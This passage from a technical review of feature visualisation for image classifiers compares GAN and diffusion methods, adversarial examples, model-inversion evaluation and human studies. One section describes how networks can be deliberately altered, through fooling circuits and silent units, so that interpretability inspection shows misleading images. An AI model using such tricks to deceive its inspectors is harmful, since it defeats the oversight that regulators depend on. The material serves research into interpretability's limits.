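Even if a generator left nothing out and added nothing, a high-scoring image could still mislead, because classifiers make mistakes. The search looks only for a high score, so it can find an image the classifier gets wrong as easily as a good example of the class. Searching in pixel space usually produces a fooling image that is obviously wrong, but with a generator the same kind of mistake may look like an ordinary photograph.

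### Realistic images that fool a classifier

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, looked for such mistakes on purpose. They gave an AC-GAN one class label, such as the digit 3, and searched the noise codes for an image that a classifier would assign to another class, such as 8. The search minimises

$$-\log P_{\text{target}}(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log Q_{\text{source}}(x), \qquad x = G(z, \text{source})$$

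Here $P$ is the probability from the classifier under attack, $Q$ is the probability from a second classifier that the GAN's training produces, and $z^0$ is the random starting code. The first term is ordinary activation maximisation with a log softmax score, except that the generator receives the label of a different class, the source class. The second term lets each of the $m$ code numbers move freely within $\epsilon$ of its starting value and penalises larger moves, which keeps the images varied. The third term favours images that the second classifier still assigns to the source class.

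Only people can settle whether an image really shows a 3. Five crowd workers therefore labelled each image, with the option of rejecting it as no digit at all, and the majority decided. On real handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time. The table gives the results for three classifiers that researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes:

| Classifier's task | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of small pixel changes | Success of the latent search |
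|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Gender of a face (CelebA) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the pixel attack had to stay close to an existing image and the latent search did not. Still, they show that resistance to small pixel changes offers little protection against a search through a generator. Two other digit classifiers came with a mathematical guarantee that changing every pixel by up to a tenth of its range could fool them on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images, respectively. The latent search fooled them in 86.6% and 88.8% of attempts. The guarantees still hold, because they cover changes to existing images and the latent search generated new ones.

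When annotators saw a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the generated one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the classifiers' errors may therefore come from slightly unnatural strokes in the generated images.

Song and colleagues explain why such codes are easy to find by treating the score as roughly linear in the code, $S(G(z)) \approx w^{\top} z + b$. If every code number moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

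$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i|$$

With 128 code numbers, an average slope of 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score rises by 6.4, although no code number moves by more than a tenth of its standard deviation. The small changes add up in the score, but a person may notice no difference in the image.

This argument also applies when the label is right. Suppose a search for "lawn mower" starts from a picture of a mower. Small, scattered changes may cause most of the rise in the score, while an observer credits the redder paint or longer grass because those changes are visible. The experiment shows that many of the generator's codes produce images whose high scores have little to do with what people see in them, but it does not measure how often this mistake would occur in an ordinary search.

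The same images fooled five other digit classifiers less often. These classifiers correctly labelled 77.1% to 95.1% of the valid images, compared with 95.8% to 99.5% of ordinary digits. Checking the images with a second classifier would therefore have exposed most of the mistakes, but the same check has worked badly in model inversion.

### Model inversion and the second classifier

A model inversion attack has a known right answer, because the reconstructed face should look like a particular person. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on photographs of the same people, assigns the reconstruction to that person. They use a second classifier because of the problem that Song and colleagues exploited. *DiffMI* (2025), which describes an attack on face recognition, warns that a reconstruction can score highly because its artefacts exploit one network's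 weaknesses, even if it lacks the person's real features. It therefore measures success with networks that were not used in the search.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested whether the usual second classifier is a good judge. They repeated 27 published set-ups and gave the reconstructions to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. Gemini received each reconstruction with four photographs of the target and answered whether they showed the same individual, or the same breed in the case of dogs. Some of the results were:

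| Attack | GAN's training pictures | Success according to the second classifier | Success according to Gemini | Share of Gemini's rejects that the second classifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play Attacks | photographs of faces | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| Qiu and colleagues | photographs of faces | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% |
| Qiu and colleagues | faces in works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
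| Pseudo Label-Guided | photographs of celebrities | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
| Plug & Play Attacks, dog breeds | photographs of animals | 81.98% | 74.58% | 61.07% |

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 94.58% of the reconstructions that Gemini labelled a match and 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected, so its acceptance was almost no evidence of likeness. The third row is the most relevant to activation maximisation. A generator trained on faces in art could hardly ever produce a likeness of the target, yet the search still found images that two classifiers assigned to that person. When a generator can't produce the features that a class really has, the search may still return a convincing picture of something else that gets a high score.

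Gemini makes mistakes as well. On pairs of real photographs, it recognised 93.84% of the matches and wrongly accepted 4.41% of the pairs that showed different people. If it errs equally often on reconstructions, its figure of 28.37% corresponds to a true rate of

$$\frac{28.37 - 4.41}{93.84 - 4.41} \approx 26.8\%$$

so these errors are far too small to explain the gap.

As a control, Ho and colleagues also assigned photographs of random strangers to targets at random and counted how often the second classifier classified the face as its assigned target. It did so for 0.94% of the strangers, but for 89.04% of the failed reconstructions from the same set-up. In two further comparisons, the figures were 0.22% against 73.95%, and 0.00% against 97.55%. They conclude that many failed reconstructions contain adversarial features, which are patterns that raise the score in several classifiers without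 making the face look like the target.

The control establishes that the search caused the agreement, but it is less clear that the cause is invisible to people. A classifier only has to pick the best match among its known people, so a real feature such as the hairline or jaw shape may be enough for the classifier but not for a judge asked whether two pictures show the same person. Photographs of strangers who closely resemble the target would have been a stricter control.

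According to Ho and colleagues, almost all recent studies of model inversion rely on a second classifier. The success rates used to choose one score over another, such as the logit over max-margin, are therefore probably too high and may be in the wrong order. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a 2024 survey, recommends reporting both the attack's success and how closely the reconstruction resembles its target, because no single measure is enough.

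Inception recognized most PPGN images, but for the same reason, this is weaker evidence than it seemed that the images depend on more than AlexNet's peculiarities. Both networks learned the same classes from ImageNet, so they may share errors. A network trained for a different task provides a more independent check.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, as such a judge for class images made without a generator. An earlier method, DeepInversion, made images for a DenseNet-121 classifier. The classifier assigned all of them to the intended class, but CLIP did so for only 10.00%. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 100% and 29.90%. CLIP classified about 70% of real photographs correctly, so its own errors explain only part of the difference.

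### Networks built to mislead the search

An image can also mislead because someone has altered the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if a unit's image can change while the unit's behaviour on relevant test data stays the same. They built networks in which this happens.

Their first method adds a small "fooling circuit" to a trained network. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The goal is a new unit $A$ that responds to photographs exactly as $F$ does but produces an image of a doughnut when someone visualises it. A small extra network $E$ looks at the input and returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The circuit then computes

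$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

where $k$ is a constant larger than any value that $D$ or $F$ can take. Let $k$ be 100. For a photograph of a feather with $F = 8$ and $D = 1$, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is 0, $C$ is 8 and $A$ is 8. For a synthetic image with $F = 2$ and $D = 5$, $E$ is 0, so $B$ is 5, $C$ is 0 and $A$ is 5. During activation maximisation the image is synthetic at every step. Only $D$ then affects $A$, and the gradient leads to a doughnut.

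The detector $E$ learned from about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images taken from all stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. The task is easy because the search starts from random noise and never produces anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit for each of the 1,000 class units of Inception-V1, so that the visualisation of every class showed the image of another class. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first choice is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 88.858% to 88.330%. In another version, they replaced $D$ with a filter whose weights stored a picture of the Mona Lisa, and the visualisation showed that picture.

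The second method needs no detector. It uses silent units, which stay at zero for every image in the training set. The researchers replaced the output $y$ of a block in ResNet-50 with

$$\bar{y} = y + \max\big(0,\; \text{conv}(x, \bar{\Theta}) + b\big)$$

The new filter $\bar{\Theta}$ combines the original filter with a strong pattern at right angles to it. The offset $b$ is so negative that the added term stays at zero for photographs. A visualisation usually drives a unit far beyond any level that photographs reach, where the added term becomes positive and dominates the gradient. All 512 units in the altered layer produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

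Both methods require someone who has access to the network and intends to deceive, so they are not evidence that images of ordinary networks are wrong. They matter most when an outsider, such as a regulator, has to inspect a network that its owner has prepared. They also show that the image that maximises a unit's response can be entirely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

### How an ordinary network processes a synthetic image

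Geirhos and colleagues next looked for a milder version of the same separation in an unaltered Inception-V1. If an optimised image of a cat explains how the network handles photographs of cats, they argue, the two should activate similar units on the way to the final layer. For each layer they ranked the units by activation and computed the correlation between the rankings for two images. They then placed the result on a scale set by photographs:

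$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic, same class}} - r_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{r_{\text{photos, same class}} - r_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

A value of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do.

The similarity values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In most of the earlier layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes, showed much greater similarity within a class than the synthetic images did, so an ordinary change of dataset does not explain the result.

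The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is broader than their measurement supports, because they tested only ten classes, with ten synthetic images each, in one network. The correlation also gives every unit in a layer the same weight, whether or not it contributes to the class score. Görgün and colleagues point out that units responding to grass can be active in many photographs of birds without mattering to a unit that detects beaks. An image that left out such irrelevant content would score lower for similarity but might explain the unit better. Still, missing backgrounds alone do not easily explain the low values in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

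### What the highest-scoring image leaves open

The last part of the paper is a set of theorems. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives every image a score between 0 and 1. An observer receives the lowest-scoring image, the highest-scoring image and their two scores, and has to predict the score of any other image. Someone who ignores the two images and always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range of scores. The main theorem states that for many kinds of function, nothing better is guaranteed. For every function $f$ of such a kind and every rule of prediction, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with the same two images and scores, for which

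$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - \text{prediction}(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

An image with a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1 is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose one function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1, while a second rises steadily from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both reach their lowest score, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest, 1, at $x = 1$, so the same pair of images can serve as the lowest- and highest-scoring examples for both. At $x = 0.5$, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction based on that pair is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

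| What the observer knows about the function | Can the two images guarantee a good prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No. They do not even settle whether a new image scores nearer the top or the bottom |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as pixel values increase | No, with the same limits |
| It consists of linear pieces | No, with the same limits |
| It is convex | No, although the proven minimum error is only a quarter of the range |
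| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only whether the score is nearer the top or the bottom, and only if the rate is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

The theorems concern the worst case. They don't show how often ordinary training produces functions that mislead an observer, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. One version assumes a trained network, but only in the sense that it best fits some set of data, and those data can be whatever the proof requires. An observer who knows that a classifier learned from ImageNet has more information than that version assumes.

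The paper notes that the theorem's argument also applies to several high-scoring images and to the photographs with the highest scores, since two simple functions can agree on all of them and differ on other images. Learning how the score behaves on those other images requires measuring it there.

### What carries over to images from a generator

Geirhos and colleagues made all their visualisations with Lucent, a software library that applies the method of Olah and colleagues directly to images. None of their experiments used a generator, and their four results apply to GAN-based visualisations to different degrees.

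The theorem applies with little change, because a search through a generator still looks for a maximum. Finding the highest value of $S(G(z))$ does not determine the scores of other codes or of images that the generator cannot produce. The generator adds information about images, but not the information about the classifier that the theorem requires.

Silent units could also mislead a search that uses a generator, because they depend on scores far above those of any photograph, and XDream reached such scores with a generator. A search that keeps its scores near those of real examples, as Mishra and colleagues did for singing, would be harder to mislead this way. Geirhos and colleagues accept that limiting the search's activation might defeat their silent units, but expect that someone could adapt the trick.

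The fooling circuit would need a new detector, because images from a good GAN resemble photographs from the first step of the search, and a detector trained to spot noise might well miss them. Someone who knew which generator an inspector planned to use could train a detector on that generator's output.

Realistic images should do better in the layer-by-layer comparison, especially those from DGN-AM, whose generator learned to reproduce CaffeNet's internal features. But a good result would prove little about what a unit responds to. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, suppose that all the training photographs of cows show them on grass, and that a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the comparison without revealing that the cow is irrelevant. A generator trained on similar photographs is likely to produce such an image, so this weakness matters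 more with a generator than without one.

### Whether synthetic images help people predict a response

Researchers can also judge these images by testing whether people who have seen them can predict what a network will do. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues with only ten participants, people predicted correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. With one reference image instead of nine, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others, and accuracy was only slightly higher for units that looked especially easy to interpret than for random ones.

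A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim that synthetic images separate the cause of a response from features that merely appear alongside it. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1 and covered a different part of each of two copies with a square patch. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose which copy they thought activated the unit more. If a synthetic image shows that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face, it should help people choose correctly.

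The study recruited 323 people online and compared five groups of 50. One group saw no reference images, and the others saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mix of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. People without references were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67% or 68% (the paper gives both figures), and the other three sets gave 66% to 67%. The only significant differences were between having references and having none. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

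Simple rules did nearly as well as the participants. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch hid the plainer area. The synthetic images therefore added about four percentage points to what anyone could achieve with either rule, without looking at a reference.

This is good evidence against the claimed advantage, for the images the study tested. Like the earlier experiments, the study used the method of Olah and colleagues without a generator, and it examined units inside the network instead of class scores. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always isolate the part of the photograph that mattered. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of change and other visualisation methods. Images from a GAN might be easier to read because they look more like photographs,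 but they would then share the drawback that features that cause a response appear together with features that usually accompany them.

Later studies have mostly compared visualisation methods with one another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the patch task with 191 participants. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well images matched a class name or a set of photographs, and to describe other images in their own words. Their method, which uses no generator, adjusts an image until its activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those of real photographs. People found the results much easier to recognise than those of earlier methods. But the main tasks did not test whether people could predict which part of a dog affects the score, which is harder than recognising a dog in an image.

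### Images as sources of hypotheses

The researchers who developed these methods have not claimed that the images are sufficient on their own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017, in a passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, that feature visualisation "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. They described it as one building block to combine with other tools. The human studies are consistent with this view. In the first study, people scored close to chance without reference images and 82% with synthetic ones, so the synthetic images conveyed something real about the units, although photographs conveyed more.

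Defenders can also point out that the most striking failures depend on particular conditions. The fooling circuit requires someone to alter the network, and it leaves the visualisations of the original feather and doughnut units intact, so an inspector who looked at every unit might notice the additions. The theorem shows that the images aren't guaranteed to be right, but they could still be right most of the time.

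Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using the images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. For example, an optimised image of a mower surrounded by grass suggests that grass raises the "lawn mower" score. Comparing the classifier's scores for photographs of mowers on grass and on gravel can then test this, whether the grass in the optimised image came from the generator, the classifier, chance or some mixture of these.

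This division of labour catches false hypotheses better than it reveals missing ones. If most of a high score comes from small, scattered changes like those Song and colleagues exploited, nothing visible in the image will prompt anyone to test for them.

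## Diffusion models in place of the GAN

A GAN trained on ImageNet or faces can generate pictures of only a limited range of things. Since 2023, several studies have therefore replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures. The classifier and its score stay the same, but the search changes different inputs, and each picture takes much more computation.

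### Making a picture by repeated denoising

In training, a network called the denoiser receives pictures with added noise and learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the denoiser predicts, often in 20 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, called the text embedding, which influences every prediction.

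If $z_t$ is the compressed picture at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the share of its variance that is signal and not noise, and $\hat\epsilon$ the predicted noise, a common sampler called DDIM computes

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

The first formula estimates the clean picture, and the second puts back slightly less noise than before. DDIM adds no new randomness, so the starting noise and the text embedding determine the picture. A search can send the classifier's gradient back to either one.

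A search can also leave both inputs unchanged and adjust every denoising step, which is known as classifier guidance. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) derives it from the same sum of prior and class gradients that PPGN uses. PPGN took the prior's gradient from a single autoencoder, whereas a diffusion model learns it for every level of noise. The class gradient is harder to obtain because most of the steps involve noisy pictures. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, standard guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures, which would not be the classifier under study. Later versions accept scoring functions that were not trained on noisy pictures, for example by applying them to the estimate $\hat z_0$.

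### Cost, range and gradients

A GAN makes a picture in one pass. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses 25 denoising steps per picture in one of its searches. Each step runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Fifteen rounds of optimisation therefore take 750 passes through the denoiser, not counting the backward passes. The intermediate results do not fit in memory, so the method recomputes many of them when it needs the gradient.

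The gradient can still pass through this long chain because each DDIM step carries a rescaled copy of $z_t$ into $z_{t-1}$, which gives the gradient a direct route back to the starting noise. The route to the text embedding runs through the denoiser, and later methods that search for words have had trouble with weak gradients.

Stable Diffusion can generate a wide range of images, but it also has gaps. Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with dogs and generated a person. The optimisation then restored the background but could not produce the dog.

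### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN's first use is to find pictures that classifier $f$ assigns to class $y$ and classifier $g$ does not:

$$\max \; p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

The picture $x$ starts from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. The search can change the starting noise and, separately for each denoising step, the embeddings of the prompt and the empty prompt. At Stable Diffusion's standard sizes, these add up to nearly three million numbers, more than the 786,432 in the finished picture. A GAN's short code partly restricts the search, but here the denoiser and early stopping have to restrict it.

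With the Adam optimiser, 15 steps of size 0.00025 can change each number in the starting noise by only about 0.004 standard deviations. The step size for the embeddings is 100 times larger, so most of the visible change probably comes from them. To discourage fooling images, the method averages the score over 16 random crops with added noise.

Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with one trained to resist small pixel changes, searching for pictures that only one of the two recognised. Pictures that only the robust network recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, while those that only the ordinary network recognised had richer textures and altered shapes. Both searches used the same prompt and generator, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

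Another comparison used CLIP as a classifier, which assigned each picture to the class name whose text embedding it matched best. Compared with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP gave high scores for "waffle iron" to waffles, for "steel arch bridge" to stone bridges, and for "wooden spoon" to spoons on wooden tables. The researchers then searched a collection of web images for similar real pictures and found the same errors, although few real pictures fitted a fourth case, in which CLIP classified a bar in outer space as "space bar". CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. The errors on real photographs do not depend on Stable Diffusion, so they support the finding much more strongly than the optimised pictures could alone.

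### Neurons and altered photographs

DiG-IN can also maximise the activation of a single unit in the classifier's last hidden layer. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the unit most, and Stable Diffusion generates eight pictures of each object. The search starts from the prompt whose pictures activate the unit most on average. Four units in one network all seemed to respond to water, but their optimised pictures showed different kinds of water, and each picture strongly activated only the unit it was optimised for. For two of these units, the prompt "water" alone gave weak activations, so the search had found something more specific than the prompt.

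To make a counterfactual from a real photograph $\hat x$, the method first writes a caption for it and finds noise and empty-prompt embeddings that reproduce it. It then replaces the class name in the caption with the target's and maximises

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(x) - w \, \big\lVert (1-M) \odot (x - \hat x) \big\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to the background. A similar penalty applies to the compressed picture. In one example, changing the caption from "Walker hound" to "redbone", another breed, left the target probability at 0.00, and the search raised it to 0.99.

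Thirty people compared these counterfactuals with those of an earlier diffusion method that needs a second, robust classifier. They preferred DiG-IN's in 59.5% of cases and the earlier method's in 18.1%. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, against 40.4% of the earlier method's. The study left out cases in which either method failed to reach a probability of 0.8, so it does not measure how often they fail. Its questions were also about the pictures' appearance, and the word "redbone" in the caption can account for much of a redbone picture's realism.

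Reversing the mask keeps the object and lets the background change. Raising one unit linked to "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand, with a large effect on the class probability. For four units that earlier work had labelled as background units, 77% to 86% of the activation lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for four object units. Augustin and colleagues note that the mask inflates both sets of figures by pushing changes into the background, but this does not explain the gap between them.

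### Searching for a text embedding

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, change only the text. In the simplest version, the prompt contains one artificial word, and the search adjusts its embedding $t$ to solve

$$\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log P_c(G(z, t))\big]$$

This is BigGAN-AM's objective with a word embedding in place of a class embedding. Each optimization step uses fresh starting noise $z$. A faster sampler with fewer than ten steps reduces the computation. The prompt does not need to contain the class name, which removes one obvious source of bias.

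For CaffeNet's "bee" class, this search produced flowers without bees, while DGN-AM produced bees. The search also produced the American flag for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the GAN was confined to its training data and may have hidden CaffeNet's reliance on flowers.

The flowers suggest that a bee is not necessary for a high score, but the comparison does not establish that the GAN obscured this. DGN-AM maximises the logit, while DiffExplainer maximises log softmax, whose gradient shrinks once the class has a high probability. If a flower alone produces a high probability, the gradient towards adding a bee will be small, even if a bee would raise the logit further. Maximising the same score with both generators would show whether the difference comes from the generator or the score.

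The researchers also tested the method on 90 classes. For each class, people had labelled five important features of a robust ResNet-50 as part of the object ("core") or incidental ("spurious"). To label a feature, the method generated a picture of it and used a segmentation model to measure how much of the picture the class object filled. For animals, its labels agreed with people's more than 80% of the time when all five features had the same label. When the labels were mixed, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing because the 60 mixed classes contain equal numbers of core and spurious features. Agreement may have fallen because the search maximised the class score together with the feature, which could have given all five pictures similar content. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the drop to the human labels instead.

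In one study, 100 computer science students rated how closely the pictures resembled the highlighted parts of photographs. The average rating was 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for pictures from a pixel-level method. The researchers also report that results depend on the seed and that some searches end in unclear pictures.

### Explanations in words

An optimised embedding may not correspond to any real word. *DEXTER* (2025), by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, restricts the search to prompts a person can read. A language model, BERT, fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The search adjusts a vector of 768 numbers placed before the sentence, which changes the words BERT chooses. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed sentence in four steps, and the classifier's gradient passes back through the picture and the words to the vector.

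That gradient was too weak to work alone. The method therefore records which word has given the best average score in each blank and also trains the vector to make BERT choose it. The researchers tested the resulting prompts on 30 ImageNet classes by drawing 100 pictures for each and counting how many the classifier assigned to the target:

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | Average |
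|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06% | 86.40% | 64.73% |
| DEXTER without the extra training signal | 15.53% | 8.13% | 11.83% |
| DEXTER | 63.00% | 87.86% | 75.43% |

The search improved on the class name for classes in which the classifier relies on surroundings, but gained almost nothing for classes with core features. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 processors.

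A vision-language model captions 50 of the pictures, and a second copy of the model summarises the captions in a report on possible bias. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on classifiers that separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One classifier was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. People who knew about the imbalance rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average. The report on the younger group mentions the excess of men, but only after skin tone and idealised facial features, which the researchers had not altered, so a reader who didn't know about the imbalance might have investigated the wrong bias.

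The words were more useful in a test with birds. For a classifier trained mostly on land birds against land backgrounds and water birds against water, DEXTER found "woods" and "jungle" for one class and "sea" and "lake" for the other. The researchers used these words to find photographs with the unusual background, then retrained the classifier with more weight on the groups it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% with ordinary training. A method that took its words from captions of real photographs reached 90.7%.

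### Associations that come with the captions

A model trained on captions learns what usually accompanies a word, and these associations can override an explicit request. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a text-to-image model that was asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, and drew all three in red. Suppressing the model's internal feature for red corrected only a minority of the pictures, because the features for the objects reactivated it. The requested colour appeared reliably only after the researchers also suppressed those object features.

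If a classifier responds to a stop sign's octagonal shape but not its colour, a search with such a model will probably still return a red sign. Leaving the class name out of the prompt does not prevent this, because the model associates red with the sign itself, which the search still has to draw. In DEXTER, BERT also favours words that usually occur together. The model that writes the report is given the class name too, so it may add what it learned about the class in training.

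None of the three methods fully controls for this. DiG-IN comes closest in its disagreement search, where the starting pictures and the reversed objective show what the classifiers contributed. Its pictures of single units have no such comparison. Pennisi and colleagues trained an age classifier on data in which each age group had one ethnicity, and the optimised pictures revealed the link. This shows that the method can find a strong bias, but testing whether the pictures would differ without the bias requires a classifier that lacks it.

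*DEXTER* tests for biases from BERT and Stable Diffusion by starting some searches from a wrong word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final pictures activated the right class in 76.8% of cases, compared with 75.4% for ordinary starts. The search can therefore recover from a bad start. But the test could not detect an association built into BERT or Stable Diffusion, because all the searches used the same two models and the association would affect both sets equally.

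In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the prompt "a picture of a" plus the class name. This raised the share of successful pictures from 64.73% to 81.06%. The share rose for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. In the one clear failure, adding dark clothing to the prompt lowered the share for "rifle" by 17 points. They take the overall rise as evidence that the cues reflect what the classifier responds to.

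Part of the rise may instead occur because the cue clarifies the class name for Stable Diffusion. The success rate rose from 6% to 57% for "space bar", a name ambiguous enough that DiG-IN produced pictures of bars in outer space. A cue that mentions a keyboard would lead the generator to draw the right object, whether or not the classifier relies on the rest of the keyboard. Adding and removing the cue in photographs of real space bars would test the classifier more directly.

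### Matching real features without a generator

Görgün and colleagues avoid the generator's influence by not using one. Their method, VITAL, changes a picture's pixels directly until the activations inside the classifier resemble those for 50 photographs of the class. For each channel, it sorts the activations from all positions in the picture and in each photograph. It then averages the photographs' sorted lists and penalises the squared differences between that average and the picture's list.

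Suppose a channel responds to ostrich heads and has four positions. A picture full of heads might give the sorted values 0, 8, 9 and 9, while the photographs average 0, 0, 1 and 8. The mean squared difference is $(0 + 64 + 64 + 1)/4 = 32.25$. The penalty therefore discourages the repeated fragments that older pixel methods produced. But sorting discards the positions, so a head in the wrong place adds nothing to the penalty in this channel. This may explain why VITAL has trouble with objects that have complicated layouts, such as ambulances.

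The researchers compared VITAL with two pixel-level methods that describe the picture by its Fourier frequencies. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images and changes only the phases, while the older method can change both. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the intended class:

| Classifier | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | Older Fourier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
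| ResNet-50 | 69.11% | 66.62% | 12.87% | 6.73% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.66% | 63.53% | 7.20% | 2.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.64% | 58.70% | 9.33% | 4.87% |
| ViT-L/16 | 64.78% | 68.17% | 3.93% | 1.67% |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.83% | 55.97% | 17.53% | 10.30% |

A VITAL picture takes about 40 seconds to make, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. In a second, smaller study, 42 people used the pictures to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. For nine inner units, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL and 88.89% with MACO, and for four class units, 100% and 92.86%. Earlier synthetic images helped little on this kind of task, but 13 units are too few to settle whether these pictures help more.

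VITAL takes its prior from reference photographs instead of a generator. Its objective for a class does not include the class score, so if most photographs of mowers show grass and the classifier's layers respond to it, the picture should include grass even if grass doesn't affect the score. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62% to 47.30%. The classifier under study still recognised 99.93% of the pictures, so its score did not reveal that the references were wrong.

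For inner units, VITAL weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which removes much of the irrelevant background. Applied to the class "agaric", the same weighting left mainly the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spores. Görgün and colleagues prefer the unweighted version for classes because people find a whole mushroom easier to understand, but they accept that the unweighted version reflects less closely how the classifier reaches its decision.

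### Comparing the two approaches

Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to score whether each picture, made with or without a generator, looked more like a "good photo" or a "bad photo". A second version of the score added the class name to both phrases.

| Method | Generator | Quality | Quality with class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | none | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | none | 0.82 | 0.72 |
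| DGN-AM | trained partly as a GAN | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| DiffExplainer | diffusion | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | diffusion | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The diffusion methods score best, but Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, so the generator and the scoring model are related. The version of the score that uses the class name also favors pictures that show the class, so a picture of flowers that correctly revealed a bias in the classifier's "bee" class would likely score badly. The comparison does not include VITAL.

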